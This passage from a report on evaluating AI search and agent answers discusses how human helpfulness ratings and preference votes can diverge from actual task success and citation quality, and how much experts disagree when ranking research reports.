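People can also misjudge helpfulness. *GAUGE* (2026) examined 150 conversations in which an AI agent had a task to complete, the closest of these studies to customer service. A panel rated the transcripts without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The helpfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with actual success, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 63% of the conversations rated highly helpful had ended in failure. The raters were reading about someone else's problem, whereas a customer would eventually notice that a refund never arrived. Someone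 who gets a wrong answer about a complaint record might not find out for years.

The evidence that people can be misled includes a randomised experiment, so it is stronger than the evidence that the poorly supported answers they vote for really help them. But it doesn't show how many votes in Search Arena were mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to show voters the same answer with good and bad citations, then check later whether it had solved their problem.

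### Preference as a standard for metrics

A metric that predicted Search Arena's votes perfectly would score answers higher for irrelevant citations and extra length. Correlation with preference is therefore not always a good measure of a support metric's quality.

Preferences also vary between people. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts, four of them computer scientists, to rank long research reports by their own preference. Each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, but the experts agreed with one another only 55.0% of the time. The automatic score under test, an average of four measures of content and citations, agreed with them 51.6% of the time, which is close to the most that could be expected given how often the experts disagreed.

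For individual reports, the score's rank correlation (tau) with the experts' rankings was 0.25, and 0.36 on cases where the experts agreed. The correlations were higher for whole systems. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preference is best suited to ranking systems, and that validating a single measure requires people to judge directly what it measures. For citations, they had experts choose five to eight central claims in each report and read the evidence cited for them. Researchers can use those judgements to check whether a support score is accurate, but not whether the report was useful to the person who asked for it.
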